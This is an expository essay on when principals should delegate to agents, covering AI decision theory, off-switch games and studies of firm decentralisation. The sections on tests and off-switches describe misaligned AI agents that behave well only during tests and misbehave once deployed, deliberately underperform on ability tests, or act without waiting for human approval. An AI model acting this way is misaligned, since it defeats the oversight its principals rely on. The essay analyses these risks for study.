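In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) allow for partial alignment. Their principal weighs the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), alignment (how closely its values match hers) and reach (which options it has), and she may be uncertain about each. They ask when she should let the agent decide every question, and when she should let it decide only one kind.

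The owner does well to let the purchasing agent with a lean of 10 place the weekly order. But suppose the only two options are exactly what the line needs and 15 units more. The agent wants 10 more, and 15 is closer to that than zero, so it orders the extra 15. The owner would have chosen correctly without knowing anything about demand. Whenever two parties rank a pair of options differently, someone can construct a decision between those options in which delegating does harm, and an agent trusted with every decision is trusted with that one too. Herrmann and colleagues prove more generally that a principal who would let the agent make every decision must agree with its ranking of the options once she has learned what it believes and values. Even if the two share the same values, she must be ready to defer completely to its expectations, a result from earlier work by Dorst and colleagues.

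Trusting an agent with one kind of decision requires much less. In their example, someone will offer the principal a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will estimate either 60% or 40%. She considers the agent far too timid, because she thinks rain is certain whenever its estimate is 60% and impossible whenever it is 40%.

She should let the agent decide, whatever the price. The agent always buys below 40 cents and never buys above 60 cents, just as she would on her own. Between those prices, it buys only when it puts the chance of rain at 60%, and she believes that is exactly when it will rain. At 50 cents, letting the agent decide is worth 25 cents to her on average, compared with nothing if she decides alone. The two still disagree if the price is 90 cents and she learns that the agent's estimate is 60%, because she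 then wants to buy and the agent refuses.

She would do better if she could read the forecast and place the bet herself. But the agent expects her to lose 30 cents on a 90-cent ticket, so it has a reason to hide the forecast from her even though it wants her to win. Both want her to make money, so the bet shows only that a principal can tolerate an agent with different beliefs. The weekly order is a better example of different aims, since the owner and her agent never want to order exactly the same amount.

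The options an agent has access to can matter more than its accuracy or alignment. In an extended version by Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to those plus two better ones. By the payoffs in the example, an average box brings Alice 0.67 if she decides and 1.90 if Bob does, so she gains from delegating if he takes less than 1.23 for himself. Even an agent who tries to hurt her could be worth using if his worst option were better than her best. But an agent with access to worse options can also do more damage.

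A general-purpose AI agent is hard to confine to one kind of decision. An agent that can place orders by email can also send email about other things. The result also assumes that both sides maximise expected utility, which, according to the paper, is rarely true of neural networks.

### Drawing the limits by lot

A principal may also be unsure how likely each situation is. In the weekly order, she knew that every number from 0 to 100 was equally likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows the range and the lean but not how often each situation will arise, as when a firm enters a new market. She wants a rule that limits her largest possible regret, which is how much worse off she is than if she had known everything and chosen for herself.

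With a lean of 50 on the weekly order, letting the agent decide freely means missing by 50 units every week, or 2,500 when squared. Ordering 50 every week can miss by as much, when the right order is 0 or 100. He and colleagues show that no fixed set of permitted orders has a smaller worst case. If the rule responds to what the agent knows, the order is off by the full lean in some weeks, and if it doesn't, the owner has to guess.

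A lottery does better. In one week out of three, the owner orders 25 units regardless. In the other two, she lets the agent choose any order from 50 to 100 units. The table shows her regret for three possible values of the right order.

| Right order | She orders 25 (one week in three) | Agent chooses from 50 to 100 (two weeks in three) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 625 | 2,500 | 1,875 |
| 50 | 625 | 2,500 | 1,875 |
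| 100 | 5,625 | 0 | 1,875 |

Ordering 25 controls the agent when demand is low, while the wider range uses the agent's knowledge when demand is high. The best possible rule reduces the largest regret to about 1,665. It always allows a default order of 41 units and bans everything between 41 and 59. Above that, it may allow a range whose floor and ceiling the owner draws at random. The gap keeps the agent at the default when demand is low. If the right order is 0, for example, the agent wants 50, which is as close to 41 as to 59.

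The lottery gains almost nothing when the lean is smaller. By the paper's formula, a lean of 20 gives a largest regret of 393 with the best lottery and 400 without one, which hardly justifies using a lottery. The lottery also limits only the average regret over its draws. In a week when the right order is 100 and the lottery picks 25, the regret is 5,625, the production line stops, and the owner has to explain the decision to her staff.

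An extension of the model is more useful when the agent's aims are unknown. If the owner knows only the largest lean the agent could have, the best rule is still the one for that lean, even if the actual lean varies unpredictably from week to week. This holds only if the agent never leans further than that limit and never leans downwards, and a foe like the one in the hospital would meet neither condition.

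### Tests that look like real work

The principal can also test what the agent wants before relying on it. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until it passes and then do as it likes, in which case the principal learns nothing from the test. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) proposes a solution that isn't possible with human employees. The principal runs the AI system many times on what looks like the same task and erases its memory after each run. The agent knows that most runs are tests, but it can't tell whether the current one is.

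In the model, an aligned agent always does what the principal wants. A misaligned agent gets some benefit if it misbehaves in real work, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets 0 if the principal never deploys it. Every run looks the same to the agent, so it can only choose how often to behave well. If it always behaves well, it passes the test but then has to do work it dislikes, and if it never does, it fails the test.

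Suppose the benefit is 1 and the principal deploys only an agent with a perfect record. With one test, an agent that behaves well with probability p has an expected payoff of p × (1 − 2p), which is highest when p is 25%, so the test catches it three times out of four. With ten tests, the agent behaves well in each about 45% of the time and passes all ten less than once in 2,000 attempts. If the benefit is 9, it behaves well in each of ten tests 82% of the time and passes all ten 13% of the time. With fifty tests, it passes them all only 0.2% of the time. Adding tests makes the agent more likely to behave well in each one, but also more likely to be caught overall.

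The principal may even prefer to keep a misaligned agent. With a benefit of 9, the agent would accept real work if it could misbehave one time in ten. If good work is worth +1 to her and misbehaviour −1, such an agent is worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8 per task. She can get close to that by promising to deploy any agent that behaves well in just under 90% of many tests. But the promise has to be binding. Otherwise, if a misaligned agent is still worth having, she will deploy it whatever its test results, so it has no reason to behave. Without a binding promise, she can do no better than if she deployed only aligned agents.

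The method depends on the agent being unable to tell tests from real work, as *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also points out. Chen and colleagues relax this requirement somewhat. Even if the agent picks up clues, enough tests will still expose it, as long as every clue it could see in real work also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. If no test reproduces some detail of real work, such as a live reply from a real supplier, the agent could behave well in every test and misbehave only when it sees that detail.

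The principal must also be able to recognise misbehaviour. The model assumes that she can tell whether an action was good after the agent takes it, though not before. That is a demanding assumption when the agent understands the task better than she does. The owner could build tests from last year's orders, because she already knows how many units the line needed. She couldn't do that for a decision nobody has made before.

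Instead of erasing the agent's memory, the principal could draw the number of tests at random, so that the agent doesn't know when real work begins. But this works only if she can commit to the result of the draw. The agent knows that the last possible round must be real work and will misbehave in it. Knowing this, the principal will deploy in that round only an agent she would have trusted without any tests.

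Tests of ability raise a further problem, because an agent can score below its true ability, though not above it. Bergemann and colleagues show that the owner's best response depends on whether abler agents lean more or less. If they lean less, she can give more latitude to agents that pass harder tests, because weak agents with a large lean can't pass and strong agents have no reason to fail. If abler agents lean more, she would want to give them tighter limits, but they would fail on purpose to avoid those limits. She then does best to give every agent the same limits whatever its score. Bergemann and colleagues note that AI companies already decide how widely to deploy a model partly from its test results. Their analysis supports that practice only if abler models are also better aligned, which no theory can settle.

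### Would a helpful agent accept an off switch?

So far, the principal has protected herself against agents who want something else. But an agent that wants only what she wants may also have reason to refuse her control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) began this line of work. It describes a robot that exists to serve a human but isn't sure what she wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide whether to switch it off.

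Suppose a purchasing agent is considering a new supplier. As far as it knows, the change is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the owner, depending on what she cares about, and only she knows which. Acting at once is worth +2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent waits, the owner will approve a good change and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth +5 on average. The agent accepts her control because her knowledge makes waiting worth 3 more than acting at once, for both of them. If the agent were certain that the new supplier was better, it would gain nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want designers to build agents that are uncertain about their own objectives.

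The argument is weaker if the owner makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, waiting is worth 2.6 and the agent should still wait. At 40%, waiting is worth 1.8 and it should act. The break-even error rate is 37.5%. For an agent that is 90% sure the supplier is good, the break-even rate is only about 6%. So a confident agent will accept an off switch only from someone who almost never misuses it, and that confidence may be misplaced.

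Later papers have removed other assumptions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lists several of these papers. Carey dropped the requirement that both sides have the same payoff, and Wängberg and colleagues varied how the human makes mistakes. Freedman and Gleave showed that the main results hold only if asking the human does not lower the payoff. In the example, an agent would stop waiting once getting an answer lowered the payoff by more than 3. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who has private knowledge of her preferences and a limited ability to reason.

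Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, apply similar reasoning to orders. Because people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that works out those preferences can do better than one that follows each order literally. For example, if the owner has chosen the cheaper of two suppliers nine times and then picks the more expensive one, the tenth order may be a mistake. But if she has begun to care about delivery times and the robot considers only price, it will overrule a deliberate choice. Milli and colleagues find that robots do worse when they misjudge what people care about or how rational people are. They suggest robots should use judgement about when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

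### When the agent has private knowledge

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. The game therefore leaves out the situation in which people most need an agent, when it knows something they don't. Garber and colleagues give each side some private knowledge and find that a perfectly helpful AI system sometimes shouldn't wait for the human to decide, even if the human is perfectly rational.

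In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
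| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

As in Tong's warehouse, a question is informative only if the agent doesn't always ask. If the AI always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from its question. She expects −1 on version 1.0 and refuses, and she expects +2 on version 2.0 and agrees, so the average payoff is +1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the old code brings +1 on average. The AI now asks only about new code, so the user's agreement on version 2.0 always brings +5, and the overall average rises to +1.75. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so the improvement comes entirely from the AI asking less.

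The AI could also tell her which code it has. She would then run matching code and refuse the rest, for an average of +2, and the AI could leave every decision to her. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. In this model, then, the case against waiting depends on the agent being unable to explain itself fully. That may be realistic when the agent's reasons run to thousands of pages, but not when it could have explained them by adding a sentence to its request.

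Giving the human more information, or letting the AI send her a short message, can make the AI defer less rather than more. Garber and colleagues construct cases of each. These changes never lower the best payoff the two can reach together, but reaching it can require the AI to act alone more often. A designer who measures safety by how often an agent defers could therefore reject changes that help the user.

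They also find that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make every decision. An AI that knew all that its principal knew, including what she wanted, would never need to wait for her. But an owner who has secretly sold the building still knows something the agent doesn't, and so does anyone whose preferences the agent has only guessed. The agent also has to be right about the stakes. If old code in fact crashed version 2.0 with a loss of 5, an AI that ran it without asking would lose 1 on average each time.

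All of this assumes that the agent and the principal share the same payoff, which the principal usually can't verify. When an agent runs code without asking, she can't tell whether it is helping her efficiently or pursuing something else. A rule that it must always wait protects her against the second possibility. In the file example, the rule lowers the payoff by 0.75 per task if the AI is helpful. Suppose an AI with other aims would do 100 units of harm by acting alone, and the user would stop it if it had to ask. The rule is worth having if the chance of such an AI is above about 0.7%. But a user who knows less than the agent won't always spot a harmful request. If she would stop only one in ten, the chance would have to be above about 7%.

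## Which firms let subordinates decide?

In the models so far, a principal should give an agent more latitude when she knows little and the agent's lean is small. Companies make this choice when they decide what a plant manager may do without asking head office. The more decisions a firm leaves to plant managers or front-line staff, the more decentralised it is.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2007), in *Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm*, compared a model of this choice with surveys of French and British firms from the 1990s. They found more decentralisation in young firms, in firms whose productivity was close to that of the best in their industry, and in industries where firms differ widely. They argue that head office has to rely on the manager when it can learn little from other firms' experience.

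### Learning from firms that went first

Suppose the owner buys a new kind of machine that her plant can install in one of two ways, only one of which will work. The same way works for most firms, but each firm has a 20% chance of being an exception. The plant manager knows which way is right for this plant, but the way he personally prefers is the right one only 70% of the time. The owner has only the public record of which way worked for each firm that installed the machine earlier.

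The table shows the results of applying the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues to these invented numbers. The lead is the number of earlier firms for which one way was right, minus the number for which the other was right.

| Lead among earlier firms | Chance that the owner picks the right way | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Manager |
| 1 | 68% | Manager |
| 2 | 76% | Owner |
| 3 | 79% | Owner |
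| Very large | 80% | Owner |

The manager has the same knowledge and preferences in the last row as in the first. He loses the decision because the owner has learned enough from other firms to decide better than he does. Control should therefore shift to the owner as experience with a technology accumulates, and back to the manager when the next untried technology arrives. Firms at the technological frontier keep delegating because they regularly face technologies that nobody has tried.

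A firm that lags behind usually has plenty of examples to study. With ten earlier adopters, the chance of a lead of two or more is 97%. But adding an adopter doesn't always raise that chance. It is 68% with two earlier adopters and only 52% with three, because three firms can split two to one, which is a lead of only one. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that whole numbers cause reversals like this one, but ignore them in their data analysis.

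Other firms' experience is less useful when firms differ more. If each firm had a 28% chance of being an exception, the owner would need a lead of four before she did better than the manager, and with ten earlier adopters she would have that lead only 71% of the time. If the chance were 30%, she could never do better than the manager, however many firms she watched.

A similar argument applies to a firm's age. Suppose what works for a particular firm tends to stay the same from one technology to the next, perhaps because of its staff or its culture. A new firm should then delegate, because it lacks the past experience that an old firm can draw on. Acemoglu and colleagues work out this case separately, assuming that firms learn only from their own experience.

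The owner might instead pay the manager a bonus for choosing correctly. In the model the manager has no money of his own, so the owner can't charge him for the job beforehand and the bonus comes entirely out of her profits. If he cares enough about getting his own way, a bonus large enough to change his decision costs her more than his bad choices do.

### What the surveys asked

No survey records how many firms tried each technology before a given firm did, or how often managers choose what the owner would have wanted, so Acemoglu and colleagues had to use stand-ins for both. The three data sets also measure decentralisation in different ways.

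| Survey | Firms or sites studied | Sign of decentralisation |
|---|---|---|
| French manufacturing survey, 1997 | 3,570 firms | The firm has profit centres |
| French workplace survey, 1998 | 1,258 sites belonging to larger groups | The site's manager reports full or important autonomy over investment, or the site has removed a layer of management |
| British workplace survey, 1998 | Manufacturing sites of firms with several sites | The site's manager can recruit staff without consulting headquarters |

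A profit centre is a unit whose manager is responsible for both its revenue and its costs. The manager can usually buy equipment, hire staff, set pay and manage stock. The manager of a cost centre decides less, because someone higher up sets the quantity or quality of output and leaves the manager to produce it cheaply. About 30% of the French firms had profit centres.

Unlike the question about investment, this measure doesn't depend on managers' opinions of their own importance. But a firm could hold a manager responsible for profits without giving him much control over them. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is unusual because it would discourage the manager, though they accept that some firms probably work that way. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the measure is closer to formal authority than to real authority.

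They measured each French firm's distance from the frontier by comparing its output per hour, after subtracting the cost of materials, with that of the firm at the 99th percentile of its industry. They measured variety mainly by the gap in productivity growth between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles of growth in each industry. They also measured how much each firm's mix of products resembled those of other firms, giving more weight to firms that invested heavily in information technology.

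The British data were less detailed. Acemoglu and colleagues couldn't match individual sites to productivity records, so they had no measure of each site's own productivity. For competition, they relied on whether managers reported having no competitors, some or many.

### How large the differences were

In the 1997 French survey, 30% of firms had profit centres. A firm half as productive as the frontier was estimated to be about 12 percentage points less likely to have them than a firm at the frontier. Firms in an industry where the gap in growth rates was 10 points wider were about 3 points more likely to have them. Compared with firms at least 20 years old, firms under five were 17 points more likely to have profit centres, firms between five and ten were 7 points more likely, and firms between ten and twenty were 4 points more likely.

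The pattern also holds among the 2,555 firms that made at least 80% of their sales in a single industry, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because profit centres suit companies with many product lines. The frontier result depends more on definitions. If an industry's frontier is twice as high and a firm's own productivity is the same, the firm is about 16 percentage points less likely to have profit centres. When Acemoglu and colleagues set the frontier at the 90th percentile instead of the 99th, the difference falls to 7 points and is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

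Causation might also run the other way, with profit centres making a firm more productive and so bringing it closer to the frontier. To deal with this, Acemoglu and colleagues used British figures for the same industries to predict the French ones, since a French firm's internal organisation can hardly have changed productivity in Britain. The estimated effect of closeness to the frontier rose from 0.17 to 0.46, and that of variety rose from 0.23 to 1.57. Both are still distinguishable from zero but much less precise, and the true effect of variety could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9.

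Even this method can't rule out some feature of an industry that affects both its productivity and its organisation in both countries. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their findings as "robust correlations". The result for age is also weaker because a survey from a single year can't separate the effect of a firm's age from the effect of when it was founded. Firms founded in the 1990s may have followed the management fashions of that decade.

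The evidence is weakest for the claim that firms return control to the centre as a technology becomes familiar. The model gives a good reason to expect this, and the comparison between firms fits it. But the surveys compare different firms at about the same time, so they don't show any one firm taking decisions back. The question about removing a layer of management records a change within a firm, but not whether experience with a particular technology prompted it.

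### Routine cases below, exceptions above

The owner in the machine example lacks only knowledge, but most heads of firms are also short of time. The economist Luis Garicano modeled this problem in 2000, and *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) explains and extends his model. For each kind of problem that arises in production, the firm can either train the plant manager to solve it or have him take it to the chief executive every time. The firm pays for the training once, but each escalation takes up both people's time, because he has to explain the situation and she has to explain what to do.

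If teaching the manager to handle one kind of problem takes 20 hours a year, including refreshers, and asking head office takes two hours each time, then teaching takes less time for any problem that comes up more than ten times a year. The firm should train him to deal with late deliveries, which happen every week, and let him call head office about a flood. Managers in such a firm settle the common cases themselves and refer the rare ones to head office, which Bloom and colleagues call "management by exception".

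This rule can give a different answer from the earlier models. Even in a rare case, the manager may have most of the relevant facts, but he lacks the general knowledge to use them. In an example from Bloom and colleagues, a plant manager deciding on new equipment has to learn how to discount future cash flows at the right rate. The chief executive already knows how, but she would need him to describe the project.

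Technology can change either the teaching time or the time each question takes. If a new computer system cuts the teaching time from 20 hours to four, teaching is worthwhile for any problem that comes up more than twice a year, so more decisions stay at the plant. If a new messaging system instead cuts the time for each question from two hours to half an hour, teaching is worthwhile only for problems that come up more than 40 times a year, so more decisions go to head office.

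Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2009), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, looked for these opposite effects among American and European manufacturers. Plant managers had more autonomy where firms used software that brought together data on stock, sales and production. Production workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy where firms had internal communication networks. Researchers who count all computers and networks as one kind of technology would miss this difference, since the two effects partly cancel out. These are correlations, and a firm that already wants to run its plants from the centre has good reason to install a better network.

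An AI system can reduce the training a plant manager needs to assess an investment, but it can also condense the reports from 30 plants so that a chief executive needs less explanation from each manager. The surveys predate language models, so they can't show which effect is stronger. An owner who employs an AI agent also needs time to understand its questions. The agent can write to her in seconds, but if she then needs two hours to understand the problem, its speed hardly strengthens the case for asking her.

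### Why larger firms decentralise more

Research on organisation size is older than these models. In the 1960s, the Aston studies measured the structure of dozens of English organisations. The sociologists Peter Blau and Richard Schoenherr later studied American state employment agencies. In both cases, larger organisations divided work into more specialised jobs and tended to leave more decisions to people below the top. Those in the Aston studies also had more written rules, which fits the idea of bounded delegation.

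Larger firms may delegate more only because they tend to be more complex. A tenth identical machine raises a plant's output but adds hardly any new kinds of decision, whereas a new product line, a second country or a research department adds many. In a 2004 study of Italian manufacturing plants, Colombo and Delmastro linked delegation to the complexity of a plant's operations and organisation, as well as to its communication technology and ownership. That suggests complexity explains much of the effect of size, though the two are hard to separate because few firms grow large and stay simple.

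Garicano's model explains the connection through the chief executive's time. Suppose each plant has one problem a week and she spends two hours on each problem that reaches her. In a 40-hour week, she can deal with 20 problems. If plant managers settle half their problems themselves, she can run 40 plants, and if they settle 80%, she can run 100. The model leaves out any other reason why a larger firm might be harder to manage.

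Bloom and colleagues add trust, by which they mean the share of delegated problems that the chief executive expects managers to handle as she would wish. A manager might take a bribe from an equipment supplier, for example, or make mistakes. Suppose a plant produces 1 unit of profit before pay and training if someone handles its problem properly, and nothing otherwise. The chief executive always handles a problem properly. Pay and training cost 0.70 per plant if the manager learns to settle half of his problems, and 0.75 if he learns to settle 80%. The table shows the firm's total profit.

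| Delegated problems that managers handle properly | Managers settle half (40 plants) | Managers settle 80% (100 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 17 |
| 60% | 4 | −7 |

A chief executive who trusts her managers does better with a larger, more decentralised firm, while one who doesn't should make more of the decisions herself and run fewer plants, because the extra plants would lose money under her. Trust therefore increases both decentralisation and size, so the two will be correlated across firms even if neither causes the other.

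The same reasoning predicts that firms delegate more to skilled managers, who are cheaper to train. Bloom and colleagues see this correlation in their data but don't claim to have tested the prediction, because they couldn't identify changes in the supply of skills that were independent of how firms organise themselves.

### Trust across countries

To test the prediction about trust, Bloom and colleagues collected data on almost 4,000 firms in 12 countries. They measured how much each firm's headquarters let plant managers decide about investment, hiring, production and sales. Firms in the United States and northern Europe were the most decentralised, and those in southern Europe and Asia were the most centralised. Firms were also more decentralised if their headquarters were in regions where people trust each other more, even after allowing for differences between countries and for the quality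 of each firm's management.

High-trust regions may differ in many ways besides trust, so Bloom and colleagues also compared foreign-owned plants within the same country. These plants share local laws and labour markets but have parent companies from different places. In California, for example, a Swedish company's plant would typically have more autonomy than a French company's, because trust is high in Sweden and relatively low in France. The pattern holds even when all of a plant's managers are local, so companies seem to bring their way of organising with them.

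Delegation seems to depend most on how much people in the parent company's country trust people in the host country. To isolate the effect of this trust, Bloom and colleagues used the part that can be predicted from the two countries' religious similarity. They argue that a firm's organisation can't have caused that similarity. This is better evidence of causation than the French surveys offer for the frontier. But the method works only if religious similarity doesn't affect delegation in other ways, such as through shared business habits that make a distant plant easier to understand.

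Factors other than trust probably matter too. An earlier version, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2009), also links decentralisation to the rule of law, competition and non-hierarchical religions, and attributes four fifths of the variation between countries to these factors together. In a later draft, Bloom and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in their data to trust. Neither figure deserves much weight, because a handful of national characteristics can fit most of the differences between so few countries. The link with competition has some independent support, since Acemoglu and colleagues found that French firms with profit margins 10 points higher were about 7 points less likely to have profit centres.

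### Does size come first?

Larger firms may delegate more because growth overloads the people at the top. Bloom and colleagues also consider the reverse explanation, proposed around 1960 by the economist Edith Penrose and the historian Alfred Chandler, that firms can't grow large unless they delegate. Chandler studied the large American companies that grew up after the 1850s. They gave regional factories and sales offices powers of their own because a chief executive couldn't direct managers hundreds of miles away. Bloom and colleagues point to India, where firms are typically centralised and smaller on average, so the most productive ones have a smaller share of the market than they would in a rich country.

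The two accounts are compatible, since a firm may delegate because it has grown and then grow further as a result. But a comparison of large and small firms in a single year can't show how much each effect contributes. The 2009 version shows that trust is associated with decentralisation even among firms of the same size in the same industry, so the association can't be explained only by trust making firms larger.

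Another common cause, Dessein and Holden (2021) suggest, is that some managers enjoy power. In their model, such managers keep decisions that people with better local information should make, and this tends to be worst at the top. As the taste for power grows, the organisation usually loses its highest layers first, so it becomes smaller and more centralised. Dessein and Holden think this could help explain why firms in developing economies tend to be both, since the personal rewards of making decisions are arguably larger there. A chief executive who enjoys power might keep placing the weekly order herself even after seeing that her purchasing agent would do it better.

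## Does handing decisions down improve results?

Comparing firms that chose their own structure can't show whether decentralising improves results. A firm with excellent plant managers will tend both to let them make decisions and to make good profits, but the delegation may not have contributed to the profits. To isolate the effect of delegation, researchers need something other than the firm's own preference to change who decides, or at least a sudden shock that hits centralised and decentralised firms alike. Few studies have either. In most of those that do, more discretion improved results on balance, but in a study of hiring, the managers who used their discretion most made worse hires.

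### When the overseer is the obstacle

Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) ran the cleanest of these tests, described in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*. They worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts who buy everyday supplies for public offices. An officer normally needs a monitor to approve each purchase. They randomly assigned the officers to four groups: one received some of the monitors' authority, one was offered bonuses for good performance, one got both, and one saw no change. Officers with more authority paid 9% less for their purchases, with no drop in quality. Bonuses alone had little effect on average.

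Giving officers more latitude lowered the prices they paid, though anyone worried about corruption might have expected them to waste more money once nobody could stop them. The reason is that some monitors tend to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, and latitude lowered prices most for officers who worked under those monitors. Bonuses lowered prices only under monitors who didn't delay approvals.

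An invented example shows why the monitor matters so much. Suppose an item has a fair price of 100. Suppliers add 15 if a slow monitor will delay their payment. The officer adds 5 through carelessness or favours to friends, or 9 if the monitor has no say.

| Price paid | Slow monitor | Prompt monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor must approve | 120 | 105 |
| Officer decides | 109 | 109 |

Taking the decision away from a slow monitor lowers the price by about 9%, even though the officer behaves worse, but taking it away from a prompt monitor raises the price. A bonus can reduce only the part of the price that the officer controls. Under a slow monitor, even a bonus that stopped all the officer's carelessness and favours would cut the price by only 4%.

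The owner checked the weekly order herself and had only her own aims. The government in Punjab had two agents, and the one it had appointed to prevent waste was causing some of it. Besides asking how far she trusts the agent, a principal needs to ask how much time and money the checking takes and whether the checker wants what she wants.

The result applies most directly to routine purchases, where researchers can compare the prices of similar goods. An officer who commissions a bridge has more ways to hide a bad deal, and the 4 extra units in the table could easily become 40.

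### When the person on the spot knows more

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat has too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules require, so it chooses where to send them. Its powers include closing a plant or cutting off its utilities. Officials could use this discretion to go easy on friends or avoid difficult visits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested what happened when the regulator had to make extra visits to plants it did not choose.

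The trial covered 960 highly polluting plants. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from the research network that took part, 481 of them received extra inspections and 479 did not. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly.

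The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator can choose, it visits half the plants less than once a year but may visit those it expects to be dirtiest ten times. The trial changed both the number of visits and the way they were assigned, so its results alone couldn't separate the two effects. Duflo and colleagues therefore fitted a model of the regulator's behaviour to the results and used it to simulate other arrangements. In the simulation, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on the model, but the difference in how many extreme polluters the visits found was observed directly.

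Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, which is compatible with the threefold advantage. Suppose one plant in ten is an extreme polluter, and inspections make a difference only at those plants. A random inspection then helps 10% of the time. If the regulator inspects plants it suspects, and its suspicions are correct only 30% of the time, its inspections still help three times as often as random ones.

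Regulators may also choose how severely to punish. Kang and Silveira studied water pollution in California, where regulators impose different penalties for violations that look alike on paper. They attribute most of the variation to differences in what it costs polluters to comply, though favouritism could produce the same pattern. If one plant can fix a leak for $10 and another would have to spend $100, a $20 penalty gives only the first a reason to fix it. They estimate that making regulators ignore such differences would raise the cost of enforcement and reduce compliance among the polluters who do the most harm. These estimates also come from a model, which they fitted to a period when California tightened enforcement.

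Hiring managers also seem to have an advantage over head office, since they meet the applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs and let managers overrule its recommendations. The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, according to an earlier version by Li, Hoffman and Kahn, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to overrule the test made worse hires on average.

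Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule a hiring test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know more. The managers who most often overruled the test made worse hires than the others. If they had overruled it only when they noticed something it missed, they should have hired at least as well.

Some of the exceptions may still have been good. Suppose workers whom the test recommends stay 110 days, and a manager overrules it for one hire in five. Half of his exceptions have a sound basis, and those workers stay 120 days. The other half rest on a shared love of football, and those workers stay 70. The exceptions average 95 days, so all his hires together average 107. The firm would gain three days per hire by banning all exceptions and four by banning only the bad ones. But head office can check a test score and not an impression from an interview,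 so it may have to choose between allowing exceptions and banning them all. A firm that cares less about how long people stay, and more about something the test doesn't predict, would have a weaker case for a ban.

The inspectors in Gujarat and the hiring managers both had some private knowledge and fallible judgement, but the alternatives to their judgement differed. Random assignment uses no information about the plants, so a regulator with mediocre information could easily beat it. The hiring test was informative enough that a manager needed good reasons to improve on it. The plant manager in the machine example lost the right to decide for a similar reason. Reliable emission readings from every plant could also weaken the case for trusting the regulator's suspicions, and Duflo and colleagues expect better monitoring to reduce emissions.

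### When conditions change suddenly

A recession can widen the knowledge gap within months, because head office's information about the market goes out of date while plant managers see which customers are cancelling. But a recession also calls for closures and redundancies that a plant manager may be reluctant to make. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, call these the "localist" and "centralist" views and use the Great Recession of 2008–09 to test them against each other.

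"Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times" finds that in the industries hit hardest by the Great Recession, firms that had delegated more power from headquarters to plant managers beforehand outperformed centralised ones. It uses two large data sets, one of firms in ten OECD countries and one of establishments in the United States. It identifies the hardest-hit industries by the fall in their exports and by the durability of their products, since households and firms can put off replacing a car or a machine but can't put off buying food.

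Firms were not randomly assigned to be decentralised, but the comparison is stronger than an ordinary survey because better management alone should help a firm in any industry, while the localist view predicts an advantage mainly where conditions changed most. Decentralised firms might instead have gained because managers who feared bankruptcy stopped padding their budgets, which would reflect less bias rather than the use of local knowledge. Aghion and colleagues report that their result holds after accounting for this explanation and for changes in coordination costs. They also found support for the localist view when they measured turbulence by how quickly products entered and left the market and by how volatile share prices were.

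In their 2017 draft, Aghion and colleagues attributed about 15% of the differences between countries' growth after the crisis to how decentralised their firms were. That estimate extrapolates from firms to whole economies, which also differed in their banks, budgets and exchange rates. In the published version, Aghion and colleagues conclude more cautiously that decentralisation helps the average firm in bad times and will be the wrong choice in many other settings.

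### Whose results improve?

A subordinate with more latitude may do very well on one measure and badly on others that the principal also cares about. In *The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes*, Kala (2024) found this among India's state-owned firms. The government gave some of their managers more latitude over strategic decisions, such as expanding capacity and forming joint ventures. The managers used it, and value added (a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services) rose. But the firms also provided less housing for their employees and increased their markups, the gap between their prices and their production costs.

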